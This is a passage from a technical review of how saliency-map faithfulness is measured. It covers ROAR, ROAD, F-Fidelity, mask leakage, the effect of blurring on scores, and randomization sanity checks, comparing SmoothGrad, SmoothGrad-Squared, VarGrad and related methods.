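The sign of the scores may partly explain the gap between SmoothGrad and its squared variants. SmoothGrad ranks pixels with strongly negative scores last, even though they can be just as useful for classifying the image as pixels with positive scores. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad produce no negative scores. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) similarly notes that its version of ROAR, which measures prediction error, should be sensitive to the magnitude of the scores and not their signs.

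The companion test supports this explanation. The next table compares Food101 accuracy when only the top-ranked 10% of pixels remain and when only the bottom-ranked 10% remain. Keeping only the bottom 10% is the same as removing the top 90%.

| Ranking | Top 10% remain | Bottom 10% remain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.13 | 68.37 |
| Plain gradient | 78.82 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 82.35 | 80.87 |
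| SmoothGrad | 83.30 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 73.05 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 74.24 | 15.69 |

The top and bottom tenths of SmoothGrad's ranking were both much more useful to the retrained model than a random tenth of the image. The pattern was the same on Birdsnap, where accuracy was 64.64% with the top tenth, 65.02% with the bottom tenth and about 38% with random pixels. The bottom tenth is probably useful because it contains the pixels with large negative scores. If so, SmoothGrad's poor ROAR result shows that ranking by signed score leaves many important pixels until last, not that its largest scores, ignoring sign, fall on unimportant pixels.

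SmoothGrad also had the highest accuracy of these methods when only the top tenth of pixels remained, about ten points above SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues gave this test little weight because the methods' scores were closer together than in ROAR. Another reason for caution is that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, as Srinivas and Fleuret point out.

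Sign is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. Hooker and colleagues also squared the maps of the three base methods without averaging them, which ranks pixels the same way as taking absolute values. All three became slightly better than random. The gain was largest for Guided Backpropagation, at 8.43 percentage points with 90% of the pixels removed. By comparison, SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared maps, beat random by 60 points on Food101.

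The table of accuracies does not include SmoothGrad ranked by absolute value. Since SmoothGrad-Squared differs from this version only by adding the variance of the gradients, comparing the two would show how much the variance contributes. In the tests without retraining described earlier, absolute SmoothGrad nearly matched SmoothGrad-Squared on medical scans and scored about 70% as high on Food101. The gap in ROAR might therefore be much smaller for absolute SmoothGrad, but those tests measured something different and can't confirm this.

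VarGrad leaves out the average gradient yet did about as well as SmoothGrad-Squared, which shows that the variance is enough by itself. Hooker and colleagues note that for many images the mean gradient is much smaller than the mean squared gradient, so the two methods give similar maps. This result counts against the original argument for SmoothGrad. Smilkov and colleagues treated the fluctuations as noise to average away, but in ROAR their size was a very good guide to which pixels to remove.

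Hooker and colleagues didn't explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored better, but they observed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Part of the advantage may come from the shape of the removed area, because Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurrier maps tend to score better even when the blurring adds no information about the model.

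### The retrained model is a different model

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one the map explains. In the published NeurIPS 2019 reviews, one reviewer of the ROAR paper asked about a network that classifies handwritten digits using only decoy pixels in the corner of the image. A faithful map would highlight the corner. But once those pixels are removed, the retrained network can learn to read the digit instead, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score.

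Retraining can make a faithful map score no better than an unfaithful one, even with just three features. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are identical and either one determines the label, x₃ is irrelevant, and the original model uses only x₁. A faithful map ranks x₁ first, but after x₁ is removed, the retrained model uses x₂ and loses no accuracy. Accuracy would also stay the same if an unfaithful map ranked x₃ first and x₃ were removed.

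Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained networks differ from the original but argue that the results are still meaningful. If accuracy drops, they say, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If it doesn't drop, either the network didn't use those pixels or other pixels contain the same information. If the information is redundant, they expect accuracy to drop sharply once every pixel containing it is removed, so they test several levels of removal.

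This defends ROAR's good scores better than its bad ones. In the three-feature example, a faithful map could rank x₂ and x₃ in either order, since the original model uses neither. If x₃ comes second, accuracy holds until every feature is gone, so no earlier drop reveals the redundancy. Even a good score is only indirect evidence about the original model, because a person who outlined the bird in every photograph would probably get one without ever seeing the network.

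Other researchers have therefore interpreted ROAR as a test of something broader than one model's output. *GANMEX* (2020) describes it as more of an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* says that it concerns which variables matter to a model's accuracy rather than to any specific prediction. On this view, ROAR is closest to the third target from the first section, reliance across the data, but it measures what a newly trained network could use rather than what the original network used.

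Brocki and Chung suggest that this explains why their results differ from ROAR's. In their removal tests, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients beat random rankings on all three datasets. They argue that ROAR measures how much information is missing from the image, which generally differs from how much of the information used by the original network is missing. But the studies also treated the sign of the scores differently. Brocki and Chung either took absolute values or multiplied the gradients by the input, while Hooker and colleagues' main results for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad used the raw signed scores. When Hooker and colleagues squared the base methods' maps, those methods beat random rankings in ROAR too.

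ROAR scores also depend on how the original network was trained. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) uses DiffROAR, a variant that compares how useful the top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels are to a retrained network. Plain gradients scored considerably higher for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. With 10% of the pixels, the difference was roughly 10 to 30 percentage points for small fully connected networks trained on photographs of house numbers. Stronger adversarial training increased the scores further. The plain gradient's low ROAR scores may therefore be due as much to how ordinary networks are trained as to the gradient method itself.

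### Fine-tuning on random masks

Training on random masks, as Brocki and Chung did, takes less compute than ROAR because one network can be used to test every saliency map at every level of removal.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the trained network on images with random pixels or patches missing, up to a chosen share of the image. To score a map, they remove a random selection of its top-ranked pixels and measure the drop in the copy's accuracy. They never remove more than the share used in fine-tuning. For example, suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, the limit is 10%, and the test normally removes half of the top-ranked pixels. It would remove 50 of the top 100 pixels, but only 100 of the top 500 instead of 250. For a second score, they remove pixels from the rest of the image, which should have little effect if the map is good.

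To check the measure, they took SmoothGrad-Squared or Grad-CAM maps and mixed in random noise at six levels from 0 to 100%, assuming that more noise makes a map less faithful. They compared each measure's ranking of the six versions with the noise levels. The table shows the results for removing the most relevant pixels, where −1 is a perfect result and 1 is a completely reversed ranking. "Partial removal" uses random selections from the top-ranked pixels but no fine-tuning.

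| Maps and dataset | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny-ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny-ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100 almost exactly backwards, so noisier maps looked more faithful. When the tests removed the least relevant pixels instead, all four measures ranked the maps correctly in every case.

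Fine-tuning made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. In the other three cases, partial removal was already perfect without it. The experiment also can't show whether SmoothGrad-Squared is faithful, because Zheng and colleagues assumed that the original maps were the best in each series. They did not compare SmoothGrad-Squared with ordinary SmoothGrad.

F-Fidelity still computes maps on one network and uses them to remove pixels from another network's input, although the fine-tuned copy is probably closer to the original than a network trained from scratch. Brocki and Chung avoid this mismatch by training a network with random masks from the start, then explaining and testing that same network. Their result depended on the type of mask. When they trained with an existing technique that covers one random rectangle per image, removing the pixels with the most negative scores still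 lowered the class score immediately. The class score rose, as described earlier, only after they trained with their own mixture of scattered pixels and small squares.

On the Food101 network trained with this mixture, signed SmoothGrad times input scored more than twice as high as SmoothGrad-Squared, whereas in ROAR SmoothGrad-Squared did far better than SmoothGrad. The main reason is that Brocki and Chung measured the class score, which rises when evidence against the class is removed. A map therefore scores higher if its signs correctly distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it. SmoothGrad-Squared can't make this distinction because squaring removes the signs.

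Brocki and Chung also looked at how the signs of the scores vary across an image. In a photograph of beef tartare, most of the strongest positive and negative Integrated Gradients scores were on the food, often close together. Removing the negative pixels raised the class score, and removing the positive ones lowered it. This suggests that the rapid changes of sign, which other researchers had dismissed as errors in the maps, describe the network accurately. If so, smoothing them away could make a map less faithful, though one photograph is weak evidence.

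The mismatch disappears if the network trained on masks is also the one people use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes this for text. It fine-tunes the language model RoBERTa with masked words, so that the model accepts missing words as normal input and needs no separate copy for testing. This did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets. Brocki and Chung's image networks, which have the same advantage, lost between 0.3 and 2 percentage points of accuracy.

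## How the shape of the removed region distorts the scores

In ROAR, the network is trained on partly greyed-out images and can learn from the arrangement of the grey pixels as well as from the pixels that remain. The outline of the removed region can therefore reveal the class, which keeps accuracy high even when the informative pixels are gone. Removing a solid block also destroys more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels, which lowers accuracy even when the block is in an arbitrary place.

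### When the outline reveals the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that identifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so removing the top-ranked pixels leaves a grey patch on the left for one class and on the right for the other. A network retrained on these images can classify all of them correctly from the position of the patch. Since ROAR treats high accuracy after retraining as a sign of a bad map, a map that highlights exactly the correct pixels gets the worst possible score.

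The effect reverses when the least relevant pixels are removed first, because high accuracy then raises the map's score. Suppose a map always ranks the top of the image lowest for one class and the bottom lowest for the other. The retrained network can identify the class from where the pixels are missing, so the map gets a perfect score even though its ranking is unrelated to the pixels' importance.

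*Don't be fooled* (2023) raises the same objection to retraining and instead trains a single evaluation model that can score any method. If the training masks are random, as they were for Brocki and Chung's networks, their positions contain no information about the class, so the network can't learn to predict the class from them.

Even a network that was not trained on masked images can respond to a mask's shape. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of a sunglasses-shaped mask, which still looks like sunglasses after the pixels inside it are removed. For classes with distinctive outlines, such as sunglasses and obelisks, blacking or greying out the object lowered accuracy much less than layer masking, the paper's own alternative. Predictions depended least on the mask's shape when layer masking was used.

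### Three terms in the score

Rong and colleagues describe the problem using mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely classes, there is one bit of uncertainty before seeing the image. The best possible classifier has perfect accuracy if the image provides the whole bit and 50% accuracy if it provides nothing. Amounts in between limit its accuracy to a range, which for half a bit is between 75% and about 89%.

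Let C be the class, M the mask (the record of which pixels are missing) and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left-hand side is what a retrained network can learn about the class from the altered image. The terms on the right are:

- **feature information**, which is what the altered image adds for someone who already knows the mask
- **mask information**, which is what the mask reveals by itself
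- **the mitigator**, which is what the mask would still add for someone who has already seen the altered image

In the left-or-right example, the mask information is one bit. The feature information is zero because the remaining background adds nothing. The mitigator is also zero because the altered image shows where the grey patch is. The total is therefore one bit, and the retrained network is always right. If the filling matched the background perfectly, the altered image would reveal neither the mask nor the class. The mitigator would rise to one bit, the total would fall to zero, and accuracy would drop to 50%, as it should when the map is correct.

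Rong and colleagues treat the feature information as the quantity a removal test should measure, but on its own it can give the best and worst maps the same score. Suppose a bad map puts the patch on the side opposite the object, leaving the object in full view. The mask still reveals the class, so the altered image adds no information about the class beyond what the mask gives, and the feature information is again zero. The accuracy after seamless filling does distinguish the two maps, because the object is still visible in one case and not in the other. Hiding the mask is therefore a better remedy than the formula suggests.

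### How much real masks reveal

To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and made maps with eight methods: Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, alone and with each of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. "SmoothGrad" in this study therefore averages Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation maps, not plain gradients, over noisy copies of the image.

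They then trained another ResNet-18 on the masks alone, with no pixel values. On masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, it classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the full images. A separate network with three convolutional layers learned to identify the pixels with the filler colour almost without error. The mitigator must therefore be close to zero, so it does little to offset the leak.

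The mask alone contains enough information to keep accuracy high after the important pixels are removed. Rong and colleagues infer that the pixel values play no important role in the evaluation. That inference is too strong, because a network that could classify images from the mask might still use the pixels as well.

A linear classifier shows one way this can happen. Its gradient for the "cat" score is its weights for "cat", which are the same for every image. So every image it labels a cat has the same mask, and a network that sees only the masks can recover all its predictions. Deep networks are not linear, but SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a blurred version of the model, which can be closer to linear. This may be why smoothed maps leak so much, though Rong and colleagues did not test it.

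The leak could also explain SmoothGrad's poor results in ROAR. Hooker and colleagues found that retrained networks did well with either the top tenth or the bottom tenth of SmoothGrad's ranking. This could be because the bottom tenth contains strongly negative scores, because both masks reveal the class, or both. The mask-only experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, since it used CIFAR-10 rather than the larger photographs in the original ROAR tests.

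Leakage also occurs outside photographs. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) retrained models on masked inputs whose labels followed logical rules. Integrated Gradients and several other methods rarely encoded extra information in the masked inputs on the simple datasets, but the masks consistently encoded it on datasets that combined features by exclusive or (one or the other, but not both).

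### Filling pixels from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues hide the mask by replacing missing pixels with values that look as if they belong there. They call the method noisy linear imputation. It relies on the similarity of neighbouring pixels, whose values on CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89 if they share an edge and 0.82 if they touch at a corner. The procedure is as follows:

1. Keep the remaining pixels and treat each missing pixel as an unknown.
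2. Write an equation that sets each unknown equal to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share an edge and 1/12 for each of the four at the corners.
3. Solve all the equations together, because a missing pixel may have other missing pixels as neighbours.
4. Add a little random noise (σ = 0.1), so that a network can't spot filled pixels by checking whether they are exact averages.

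If a single pixel is missing, and its four edge neighbours each have a value of 0.6 and its four corner neighbours each have a value of 0.3, the filled value is 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5, plus the noise. The equations are quick to solve even when many pixels are missing, because each one involves at most nine pixels.

The network that had found the grey pixels almost perfectly made many more mistakes on images filled this way. Filling the images with a generative network hid the mask even better, but it took more computation and sometimes added false features, such as new patterns on a dog's coat.

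ROAD (Remove and Debias) uses this filling and leaves the network unchanged. Evaluating one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware.

### What the correction did to SmoothGrad's ranking

The correction moved the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients from last place to first. The table shows how the four methods based on Integrated Gradients ranked on CIFAR-10, with retraining in every case.

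| Filling and removal order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour, most relevant first | Integrated Gradients | VarGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | SmoothGrad |
| Mean colour, least relevant first | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
| Neighbours, either order | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |

The first row shows ordinary ROAR. Integrated Gradients beat SmoothGrad-Squared there, but in Hooker and colleagues' tests on larger photographs, removing the pixels that SmoothGrad-Squared ranked highest lowered accuracy far more than removing those that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. The two studies disagreed before any correction was applied, so the CIFAR-10 result can't be read as a correction of theirs.

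The accuracies show what changed. These are for the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients with half the pixels removed, in percent.

| Filling | Retrained, most relevant first | Retrained, least relevant first | Original network, most relevant first | Original network, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 74.95 | 81.34 | 14.67 | 57.59 |
| Neighbours | 67.52 | 81.31 | 45.63 | 80.97 |

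When the most relevant pixels were removed first, filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels instead of with grey lowered the retrained network's accuracy from 74.95% to 67.52%, even though filling puts a little information back into the image. This is what one would expect if the grey mask had been providing clues. Filling also restored most of the accuracy that the original network had lost. With the least relevant half of the pixels removed, the original network was almost as accurate as the retrained one, but with the most relevant half removed, the gap was still 22 percentage points.

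SmoothGrad did badly when combined with Guided Backpropagation. In the ROAD test, accuracy was 64.82% after removing the half of the pixels it ranked highest and 59.69% after removing the half it ranked lowest, so the lower-ranked pixels were more useful. (The paper's text lists the VarGrad version among both the best and the worst methods, but its accuracy table suggests the second mention should be the SmoothGrad version.) Hooker and colleagues had found the reverse on Birdsnap, where smoothing helped Guided Backpropagation and hurt Integrated Gradients.

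### How consistent ROAD is

Rong and colleagues ranked all eight methods under each version of the test and compared the rankings. In the next table, 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite rankings.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, mean colour | CIFAR-10, neighbours | Food101, mean colour | Food101, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two removal orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
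| Two removal orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

There is a strong case for skipping retraining. With neighbour filling, rankings from the original network closely matched those from retrained networks on both datasets, and the check on Food101 required training more than 1,000 new models. To compare methods, only the rankings have to agree, even if the accuracies differ.

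The agreement between removal orders is much less reliable. It rose sharply on CIFAR-10, but on Food101 it disappeared for ROAD itself, which doesn't retrain, and was worse than with grey pixels. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves on Food101 were often so close that small differences could change the ranking. They also say perfect agreement may not be desirable, since one method may be particularly good at identifying irrelevant pixels.

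Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage may cause much of the disagreement between the two orders. Their results with the generative network are evidence against this. The network hid the mask best, so it should have produced the most consistent rankings, but on CIFAR-10 the agreement between orders was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. The features it generated may have caused new disagreements. Either way, neighbour filling may have helped for some reason other than hiding the mask.

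*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) handles leakage differently. It adds a trigger to a clean image, then replaces the pixels that a saliency map marks with those from the original. Because the replacements are real pixels, they reveal little about the shape of the removed region. The method requires a clean version of the image, which rarely exists for an ordinary photograph.

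### Why solid holes do more damage

Filling from neighbours does nothing about the difference between solid holes and scattered dots. Song and colleagues measured that difference on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, using two kinds of removal that ignore both the network and the image. One removes random pixels and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total size. They trained a new network each time, as in ROAR, and got these accuracies in percent:

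| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| One random rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

The random rectangle scores far better on ROAR than the random pixels, although neither contains any information about the network. This happens because neighbouring pixels are similar. The pixels around a scattered missing pixel still show roughly what was there, but nothing in the picture shows what was in the middle of a large hole.

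A blurry saliency map gives neighbouring pixels similar scores, so its top-ranked pixels form solid patches. Song and colleagues therefore predicted that blurring a map would improve its score. They tested this on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200, removing 10, 30 or 50% of the pixels and running five trials for each result. The saliency methods included the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad and Grad-CAM, mostly in squared form. They processed each map with a Gaussian blur or with max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest one nearby. This generally improved the score in both ROAD and ROAR. The improvement was largest on CUB-200. The results were inconclusive for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse.

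They also measured each map's total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is low for a blurry map. Even without added blur, methods with lower total variation generally got better ROAR scores. A linear fit on total variation explained more than 80% of the variance in accuracy for every dataset and share of pixels removed. This is weaker evidence than the random rectangles, because each comparison included only a handful of methods and a method with smoother maps could also be more faithful.

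ROAD may even favour blurry maps because of how it fills in removed pixels. An isolated missing pixel has eight intact neighbours, so its filled-in value is usually close to the original. The middle of a large hole has to be filled in from the distant edges, so it contains no detail. ROAD therefore restores more of the image for a scattered map than for a blurry one.

Researchers still use ROAD to guard against leakage. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it to compare methods on three ImageNet classifiers, and reports standard deviations of at most 0.003 across three random seeds. Deviations this small mean that the random noise in the filling hardly affects the scores, but they don't rule out a bias toward blurry maps, which would be the same in every run.

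### Blurring cannot add information about the network

Song and colleagues base their objection on the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. If someone changes a map without looking at the network again, the new map can't contain more information about the network than the old one did. In their notation, E is the explainer, which includes its use of the network, X is the image, A is the original map and Ã is the processed map. The theorem says that

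I(E; A | X) ≥ I(E; Ã | X).

If ROAR measured how much a map reveals about the network, blurring should never improve the score.

Discarding information from a saliency map can improve its score, even when images have only two pixels. Suppose the left pixel always matches the label, the right pixel matches it 80% of the time, and the network uses only the right pixel. A faithful map ranks the right pixel first. After that pixel is removed, a retrained network uses the left one and classifies every image correctly, which gives the map the worst possible score. A fixed map that ranks the left pixel first for every image contains no information about the network, but removing the left pixel lowers the retrained network's accuracy to 80%, so the fixed map scores better.

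The theorem doesn't prove that every improvement from processing a map is false. If a map ranks all the pixels in exactly the wrong order, reversing its signs corrects the ranking without adding any information. Taking absolute values discards the signs, but it can be the right choice for a test that depends only on magnitude. A map can contain all the information needed for a good ranking and still rank the pixels badly. The theorem covers only how much someone could work out from the scores, not whether the scores describe the network correctly, which is what faithfulness requires.

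In their abstract, Song and colleagues make the more limited claim that an improved ROAR ranking isn't, by itself, evidence that a map carries more information about the model. This objection doesn't refute that claim. The 2026 version is a workshop paper, which usually gets lighter review than a full conference paper like Rong and colleagues'. But its most important experiment, the one with random rectangles, is simple and shows a very large effect.

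*Saliency strikes back* (2023) treats the same kind of blurring as a repair. Its method, FORGrad, removes the fine detail from gradient-based maps on the view that this detail is noise. For each network and explanation method, FORGrad tries a range of cut-off frequencies on 1,280 ImageNet images and chooses one according to the maps' faithfulness scores. If blurrier maps score better whatever the network does, this procedure will choose a blurrier map even when the fine detail is accurate. Better scores after filtering therefore can't show whether the detail was noise. Evidence that doesn't depend on removing pixels would be more useful.

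In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) criticize removal tests more broadly. They argue from geometry that tests that alter pixels fail to distinguish between attribution methods, and they propose a test whose results don't depend on using pixels as the coordinates. Seo also co-wrote the paper on blurry maps, so the two criticisms are not fully independent.

### How much blur could explain SmoothGrad-Squared's lead

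The effect is large enough to raise doubts about the best results in ROAR, which came from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects.

SmoothGrad-Squared doesn't combine neighbouring pixels, so its maps probably form patches for a statistical reason. Suppose a pixel's derivatives at 15 noisy copies are normally distributed around zero. Their mean is then a small number, equally likely to be positive or negative, so the SmoothGrad scores of two neighbours can differ completely by chance. The mean of their squares is always positive and typically within about 37% of the true variance. If the gradient fluctuates by similar amounts at neighbouring pixels, both SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give them similar scores.

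Even if the patches reflect where the network's gradient fluctuates most, their shape gives them an extra advantage in ROAR. On Birdsnap, removing the half of the pixels that SmoothGrad-Squared ranked highest left accuracy 18 points lower than removing random pixels. On CUB-200, another set of bird photographs, removing a random rectangle left accuracy 43 points lower than removing random pixels. With 90% of the pixels removed, the gaps were 26 and 57 points. The datasets and networks differ, and a rectangle is much more compact than most masks, but the comparison shows that solid holes alone could produce an advantage as large as that of SmoothGrad-Squared.

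Blur can't be the whole explanation, however. If a blurry map's patches were placed at random, a network retrained with only the map's top tenth would be as accurate, on average, as one retrained with only its bottom tenth. On Food101, accuracy was far higher with the top tenth of SmoothGrad-Squared's ranking than with the bottom tenth, so the method does locate the informative part of a photograph. This doesn't prove that it describes the network. Photographers usually put the subject in the centre, so a map that always ranked the centre highest might also show a large difference.

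Song and colleagues tested both SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad but discussed only the trend across all the methods. They recommend reporting total variation alongside ROAR scores. A more direct check would be to blur the SmoothGrad maps until they matched the SmoothGrad-Squared maps in total variation, then repeat the test. Another would be to pair each photograph with the SmoothGrad-Squared map of a different photograph, which would keep the patches and any preference for the centre but remove the link to the network's response to that image. Without controls like these, the large gap in ROAR scores doesn't show whether SmoothGrad-Squared is more faithful than SmoothGrad, or by how much.

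## Experiments that randomize the model or its labels

Removal tests alter the image, so their results depend partly on how the network reacts to missing pixels. Randomization tests avoid this by altering the network instead. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two randomization tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One replaces the network's learned weights with random values, and the other trains a network on shuffled labels. If a method produces much the same map for the altered network as for the original, the map can't reflect what the original network learned.

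### The two checks

The weight check has four steps:

1. Make a saliency map for an image using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random values and make a new map for the same image.
3. Work down through the network, randomizing one more layer each time, until no learned weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the first one.

Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 stages on Inception v3, and layer by layer on smaller networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In another version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the rest intact to find out which layers each map depended on.

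For the label check, the researchers shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained new networks. These networks memorized the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a map stays the same after the shuffling, it explains nothing about how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

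### Measuring how much a map changes

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity. Two are Spearman rank correlations, one for the signed scores and one for their absolute values.

The rank correlation can differ between signed and absolute scores. Suppose a map gives four pixels scores of 4, −3, 2 and −1, and randomizing the weights changes these to 4, 3, −2 and −1. The rank correlation is 0.2 for the signed scores but 1 for the absolute values, because only the signs have changed.

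The third measure is structural similarity, or SSIM. For a patch A of one map and the matching patch B of the other, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where μ is a patch's mean score, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Identical patches score 1. The fourth measure divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, makes a histogram of the edge directions in each cell, and correlates the two sets of histograms.

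Adebayo and colleagues compared random noise with plain gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images to check that high values on their four measures were meaningful. Each measure averaged within 0.002 of zero.

### Which methods passed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Both failing methods' maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomized. For example, Guided Backpropagation gave virtually the same map for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays as for one with completely random weights.

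The result for SmoothGrad is less clear. Adebayo and colleagues report that its maps, like those of the plain gradient, changed substantially when they shuffled the labels. But in their summary they list only the plain gradient and Grad-CAM as passing, and they plot SmoothGrad's similarity scores without giving the values. In Yeh and colleagues' test of a single randomized layer, smoothing made signed maps more sensitive to the weights but absolute-value maps less sensitive.

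Whether Integrated Gradients and gradient times input pass the test also depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. After several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible in both methods' maps, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, and the curves for both methods coincided with the plain gradient's. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a note in which Sundararajan and Taly object that Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs, so taking absolute values may have produced the apparent failure.

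The outline remains visible because these methods multiply the gradient by the input. Adebayo and colleagues showed this by multiplying an image by two unrelated sets of random numbers in place of gradients. The image's structure dominated both products, especially for MNIST, where most pixels are black and so stay at zero.

Whether to compare maps with or without their signs depends on which kind the reader sees. A map of absolute values, which Smilkov and colleagues recommend for ImageNet, doesn't show changes in sign, so the maps of a trained network and a random one may look alike even if the underlying scores are very different.

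### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector, such as the Sobel filter used as a control in ROAR, uses no network or training data, so it would fail both randomization checks. Yet its output can look strikingly like a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues used this resemblance to show that a convincing appearance is little evidence that a map is faithful. People expect a bird's edges to matter to a bird classifier, so viewers of a map that highlights them are at risk of confirmation bias. Of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested, Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to the edge detector's.

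Even a method that uses the weights can trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3-by-3 filter, followed by a ReLU at each position and a sum over the whole image. In an evenly lit region, the filter gives the same response everywhere, so the ReLUs are either all on or all off, and the gradient at every pixel is either the sum of the nine weights or zero. Near an edge, some ReLUs are on and others off, so the gradient has a different value and the edge shows up on the map even if the weights are random. In their illustrations of this network, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient both behave like edge detectors.

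Part of any gradient map may therefore come from the network's architecture and the image, and this part can survive randomization.

### What passing and failing show

A saliency map that doesn't depend on a network's weights cannot be faithful, because two networks with the same architecture can make their predictions in completely different ways. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore call passing the randomization test the bare minimum for an explanation method.

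Passing a randomization test doesn't show that a saliency map is right. For a linear model, the plain gradient returns the list of weights. A method that returned this list in reverse order would give nearly every pixel the wrong weight, but it would get the same score as the gradient, because randomizing the weights changes both maps by exactly the same amount.

VarGrad would fail the randomization check on a linear model, because its map is all zeros whatever the weights are. It still did very well in ROAR, where a map can score well without being faithful to the network.

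### The choice of task

Failing the test doesn't always show that a method ignores the weights either. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a random network may respond to it. A map that highlights the digit could then be correct for both the trained and the random network, and we couldn't judge the method by the similarity of its maps. They suspect the same problem with ImageNet, where photographs usually show one centred object.

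They treat the task as a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the experimenter uses. Their revised measure of how much the network affects the map of an image x averages over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x),

where S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The original check uses only ordinary tasks, such as naming the digit.

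Yona and Greenfeld designed new tasks for which a trained network should differ clearly from a random one:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy.
- They put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of five classes. It reached about 77% accuracy.

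In each case, Guided Backpropagation's map for the trained network differed visibly from its map for the random one. With the paired pictures, both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted only the picture that determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that both methods pass the check, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

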